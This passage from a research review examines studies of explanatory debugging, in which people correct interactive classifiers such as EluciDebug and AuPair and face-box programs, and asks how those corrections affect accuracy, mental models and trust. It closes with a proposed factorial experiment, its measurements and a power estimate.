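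The study couldn't measure whether the corrections improved the classifier, because participants were sorting strangers' mail and the original owners' folders weren't a fair standard for them. The study also had no group without the contrastive view, so the view's effect is unknown. Kulesza and colleagues mention a later experiment on a less subjective task, in which people who labeled features were significantly more accurate than people who labeled items.

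### Does understanding give people control?

*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested over five days whether people who understand a program better also correct it better. The program was AuPair, a music recommender. Users created their own radio stations and steered them, for instance by telling AuPair that a song was too mellow or that it should prefer garage rock.

All 62 participants learned how to operate AuPair. Thirty also had a 15-minute lesson on how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. On the first and last days, participants took a six-question quiz that measured their mental models. They gained 1 to 4 points for a right answer and lost 1 to 4 for a wrong one, depending on how sure they were, so scores could range from −24 to 24.

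The taught group scored higher on the quiz than the untaught group on the first day (p = 0.004) and was still ahead on the fifth (p < 0.001). Neither group's scores improved detectably over the five days of use, but the untaught group became more confident that they understood the program, going from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The benefits for control are much less clear. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with the music (p = 0.129), and neither were people with better mental models at the end (p = 0.272). But people whose mental model scores rose most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the program had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), although this explained only 7% of the variation. The link between a rising score and satisfaction was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

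Kulesza and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that these participants were significantly more likely to get the program working to their satisfaction. In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues made a stronger claim, citing the study for a linear correlation between the quality of a mental model and the ability to control the system. The data support only the weaker claim that people who learned more during the study felt their effort was a little more worthwhile. It's also possible that people who were enjoying themselves concentrated more and so learned more.

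The obstacles reported in 2011 were more frequent in pairs with less confidence in their computer skills. In the AuPair study, that confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had been through the teaching and for 16 of the other 32. The researchers found that the first figure differed significantly from an even split. A direct comparison of the two groups falls just short of significance (p is about 0.06), so the result is only a promising hint that the teaching raised confidence.

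### What correcting a classifier does to trust

Correcting mistakes might make people think worse of a program because it makes them look closely at each mistake. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) revisit a study they published in 2020 that found such an effect. In that study, people checked a program that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the program less and underestimated its accuracy, whether it was improving, getting worse or staying the same.

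The new version of that experiment had 107 participants, who each checked three rounds of 30 photographs. Some only said whether the program was right, and others also redrew the boxes. Half of each group were told that the program would learn from them between rounds, but the program was fake and its accuracy stayed at 80%.

Its results are weaker than the paper's abstract, which says that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In the 2026 analysis, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050, which the researchers count as not significant). The one significant difference was that people who redrew boxes were more inclined to think the program had got worse (p just under 0.05). Believing that the program was learning made no difference to any of these measures. The evidence that feedback lowers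 trust therefore comes mainly from the 2020 study.

Two further experiments used a task closer to Alice's. A naive Bayes classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook, and showed the five words that had contributed most to its decision. The researchers had deliberately reversed the evidence of three words, including "hardware", so that participants would have bad reasons to find. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the label and rated the words, and a third also changed the list of words. Again the program did not actually learn from the feedback, but a 45-second pause between rounds made it look as if it did.

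The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment, one with 144 online participants and the other with 94 computer science students. But all the groups in both experiments thought the classifier became more accurate from the first round to the last, although it had not changed.

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between photographs and text to how objective the corrections are. A face is either in the box or not, so every correction feels like fixing a faulty program's mistakes. The choice of the five most important words is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them may feel more like teaching. This is plausible, but they note that they didn't vary objectivity on its own. People also saw reasons in the text task but not in the photograph task, so either difference could explain the result.

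The imaginary improvement is the more important finding for anyone testing explanatory debugging. If people see progress in a classifier that never changes, their opinions can't show that their corrections worked. This weakens the AuPair results, which depend on what people said about satisfaction and effort. It also affects the higher ratings that users gave EluciDebug, but not its F1 scores.

The order in which people see mistakes could also distort their judgement. In a 2021 study that Pesenti and colleagues discuss, people who saw a program's errors early underestimated it, and people who saw its successes first relied on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues tested what happens when people can correct the errors, which they couldn't do in that study. In their first experiment, 359 people looked at 40 blurred photographs for up to six seconds each and moved a box if it wasn't on the face.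 The box was right 60% of the time, but one group saw most of the errors in the first half, another in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread.

The order had a small effect on how much people agreed with the program, but no effect on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. In a second experiment, which had two sessions with a supposed update between them, the effect on agreement disappeared. Order had slight and inconsistent effects on the quality of the corrections. A designer probably doesn't need to worry much about which of Alice's messages comes first, though nobody has checked this with words and folders.

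### Why the results differ

| Study | People | What they could correct | Did the program learn from it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues (2010) | 74 | Codes and the reasons for them | Yes | A better classifier in one version out of four |
| Kulesza and colleagues (2011) | 22 | The weight of each word | Yes | Choosing a word was the commonest obstacle |
| Kulesza and colleagues (2012) | 62 | A radio station | Yes | Better mental models, no significant gain in satisfaction |
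| Kulesza and colleagues (2015) | 77 | Labels and words | Yes | Better classifiers with a short word list, worse with all words |
| Pesenti and colleagues (2025) | 713 | The position of a box | No | Good corrections, small effects of order |
| Honeycutt and colleagues (2026), photographs | 107 | Boxes | No | People who redrew boxes saw more decline |
| Honeycutt and colleagues (2026), text | 238 | Labels and lists of words | No | No effect on trust, imaginary improvement |

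The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. The 2010 study compared the same person's labels with and without corrections to the reasons. The 2015 study compared two groups of people who had the same amount of time. Corrections might add little to the labels a person has already given, yet still be a better use of the first ten minutes than labeling.

The studies conflict more seriously on the quality of corrections, which was generally good in 2025, whereas many corrections in 2010 did harm. But the tasks differed, since anyone can see where a face is, even in a blurred photograph, while nobody knows from experience how strongly "schedule" should count for baseball. The 2025 study also counted a correction as good if it put the box in the right place. No classifier learned from these corrections, so we can't tell from the study whether accurate corrections produce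 an accurate classifier. Alice's correction was accurate in that it identified the bad reason, "stanley", but it still caused the classifier to misfile two messages.

The large recent studies use fake programs because a program that really learned would improve more for people who gave better feedback. Researchers then couldn't tell whether those people trusted it for its performance or because they had helped to shape it. But with fake programs, these studies cover only half of the loop. The older studies cover all of it, but with far fewer people, and the groups in the 2015 study differed in several ways at once.

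### A test that separates the parts

A better experiment would vary the explanation and the means of correction independently. Three kinds of explanation and two kinds of feedback make six groups. For Stanley's message they would look like this:

| | No explanation | One-sided explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | "Hockey" | "Hockey", with each word's share of that folder: team 40%, stanley 20%, schedule 10% | "Hockey rather than baseball": stanley 10 times as common in hockey, schedule twice as common in baseball |
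| Labels only | Moves the message | Moves the message | Moves the message |
| Labels and words | Also types a word and picks a folder for it | Also changes a word in the explanation | Also changes a word in the explanation |

EluciDebug's experiment lacked the group in the bottom left corner, whose members can tell the classifier that "inning" means baseball without seeing an explanation of its predictions. A change to a word should have the same strength in all three groups that can make one, and the two explanations should look alike and show the same number of words. Otherwise, one explanation might do better because its display is neater rather than because it is contrastive.

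The rest of the set-up follows from the problems above:

1. Use at least three folders, two of them similar and one not, such as hockey, baseball and medicine. People in the contrastive groups start with the runner-up as the foil and can switch to another folder.
2. Let every classifier use the same words at the start, and let the program refresh the list by the same rule in every group. Afterwards, retrain all the classifiers with all words, once with the edits and once without.
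3. Run two tasks. In the first, people build up a classifier from a few labeled messages. In the second, they repair one that works well except for a few bad reasons, which the researchers have planted and can therefore look for afterwards.
4. Give people mail that has a known right answer, and tell them what the folders are for. A later study can use their own mail.
5. Ask some of them back a few days later with a fresh batch of messages, to see whether the corrections and the understanding last.

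Five kinds of measurement are needed, because each can look good while another looks bad.

| What to measure | How | Trap to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the classifier's behaviour | People say where the classifier will put new messages, and what it would do if a word were missing | Giving one group a chart to consult |
| Accuracy | F1 for each folder, on messages that no participant can see or label | Testing on messages that people have already corrected |
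| Speed | Gain per action and per minute | Reporting only one of the two |
| Harmful corrections | Run the final classifier with and without each correction, and count the messages it puts right and wrong | Counting only the net effect |
| Trust | People estimate the accuracy, and the researchers subtract the true figure | Treating more trust as a better result |

The first measurement works only if the classifier is wrong on about half of the test messages. If it were right on 90% of them, a person who knew nothing about the classifier could score 90% by naming the correct folder each time. Some questions should involve the third folder. For example, if the question is where Stanley's message would go without the word "stanley", someone who has understood only the contrast will answer baseball, but the right answer is project.

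Speed should be measured both by number of actions and by time, because the two measures can give opposite results. With all words in use, EluciDebug's explanation group did at least as well as the other group after any given number of actions, but worse after 30 minutes. In the measure of harmful corrections, Alice's change to "stanley" would count as one message put right and two put wrong. A user whose corrections mostly had that result would be better off labeling. A person who estimates the classifier's accuracy at 85% when it is 77% trusts it 8 points too much, so an explanation that lowers the estimate toward 77% has worked.

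The experiment would need far more people than EluciDebug's, because the difference between contrastive and one-sided explanations is likely to be much smaller than the gap in mental-model scores there. That gap was about 1.1 standard deviations, which 14 people in each group would usually have been enough to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the usual 5% level would require about 175 people with each kind of explanation, or some 530 across the six groups. Even then, the test could miss a modest interaction. If contrast helped more when people could edit words, the extra benefit would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be detected as reliably. Since there are five measurements and many possible comparisons, the researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, preferably one of accuracy on unseen messages after a fixed time.

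The best design depends on the results. If editing words helps equally with and without explanations, a plain box for typing words is enough, and the explanations need some other justification. If it helps only with explanations, the loop works as its inventors intended. If the contrastive groups find the planted faults faster but predict the third folder less accurately, Alice's program should keep the contrast and add the line about where the message would go without "stanley".
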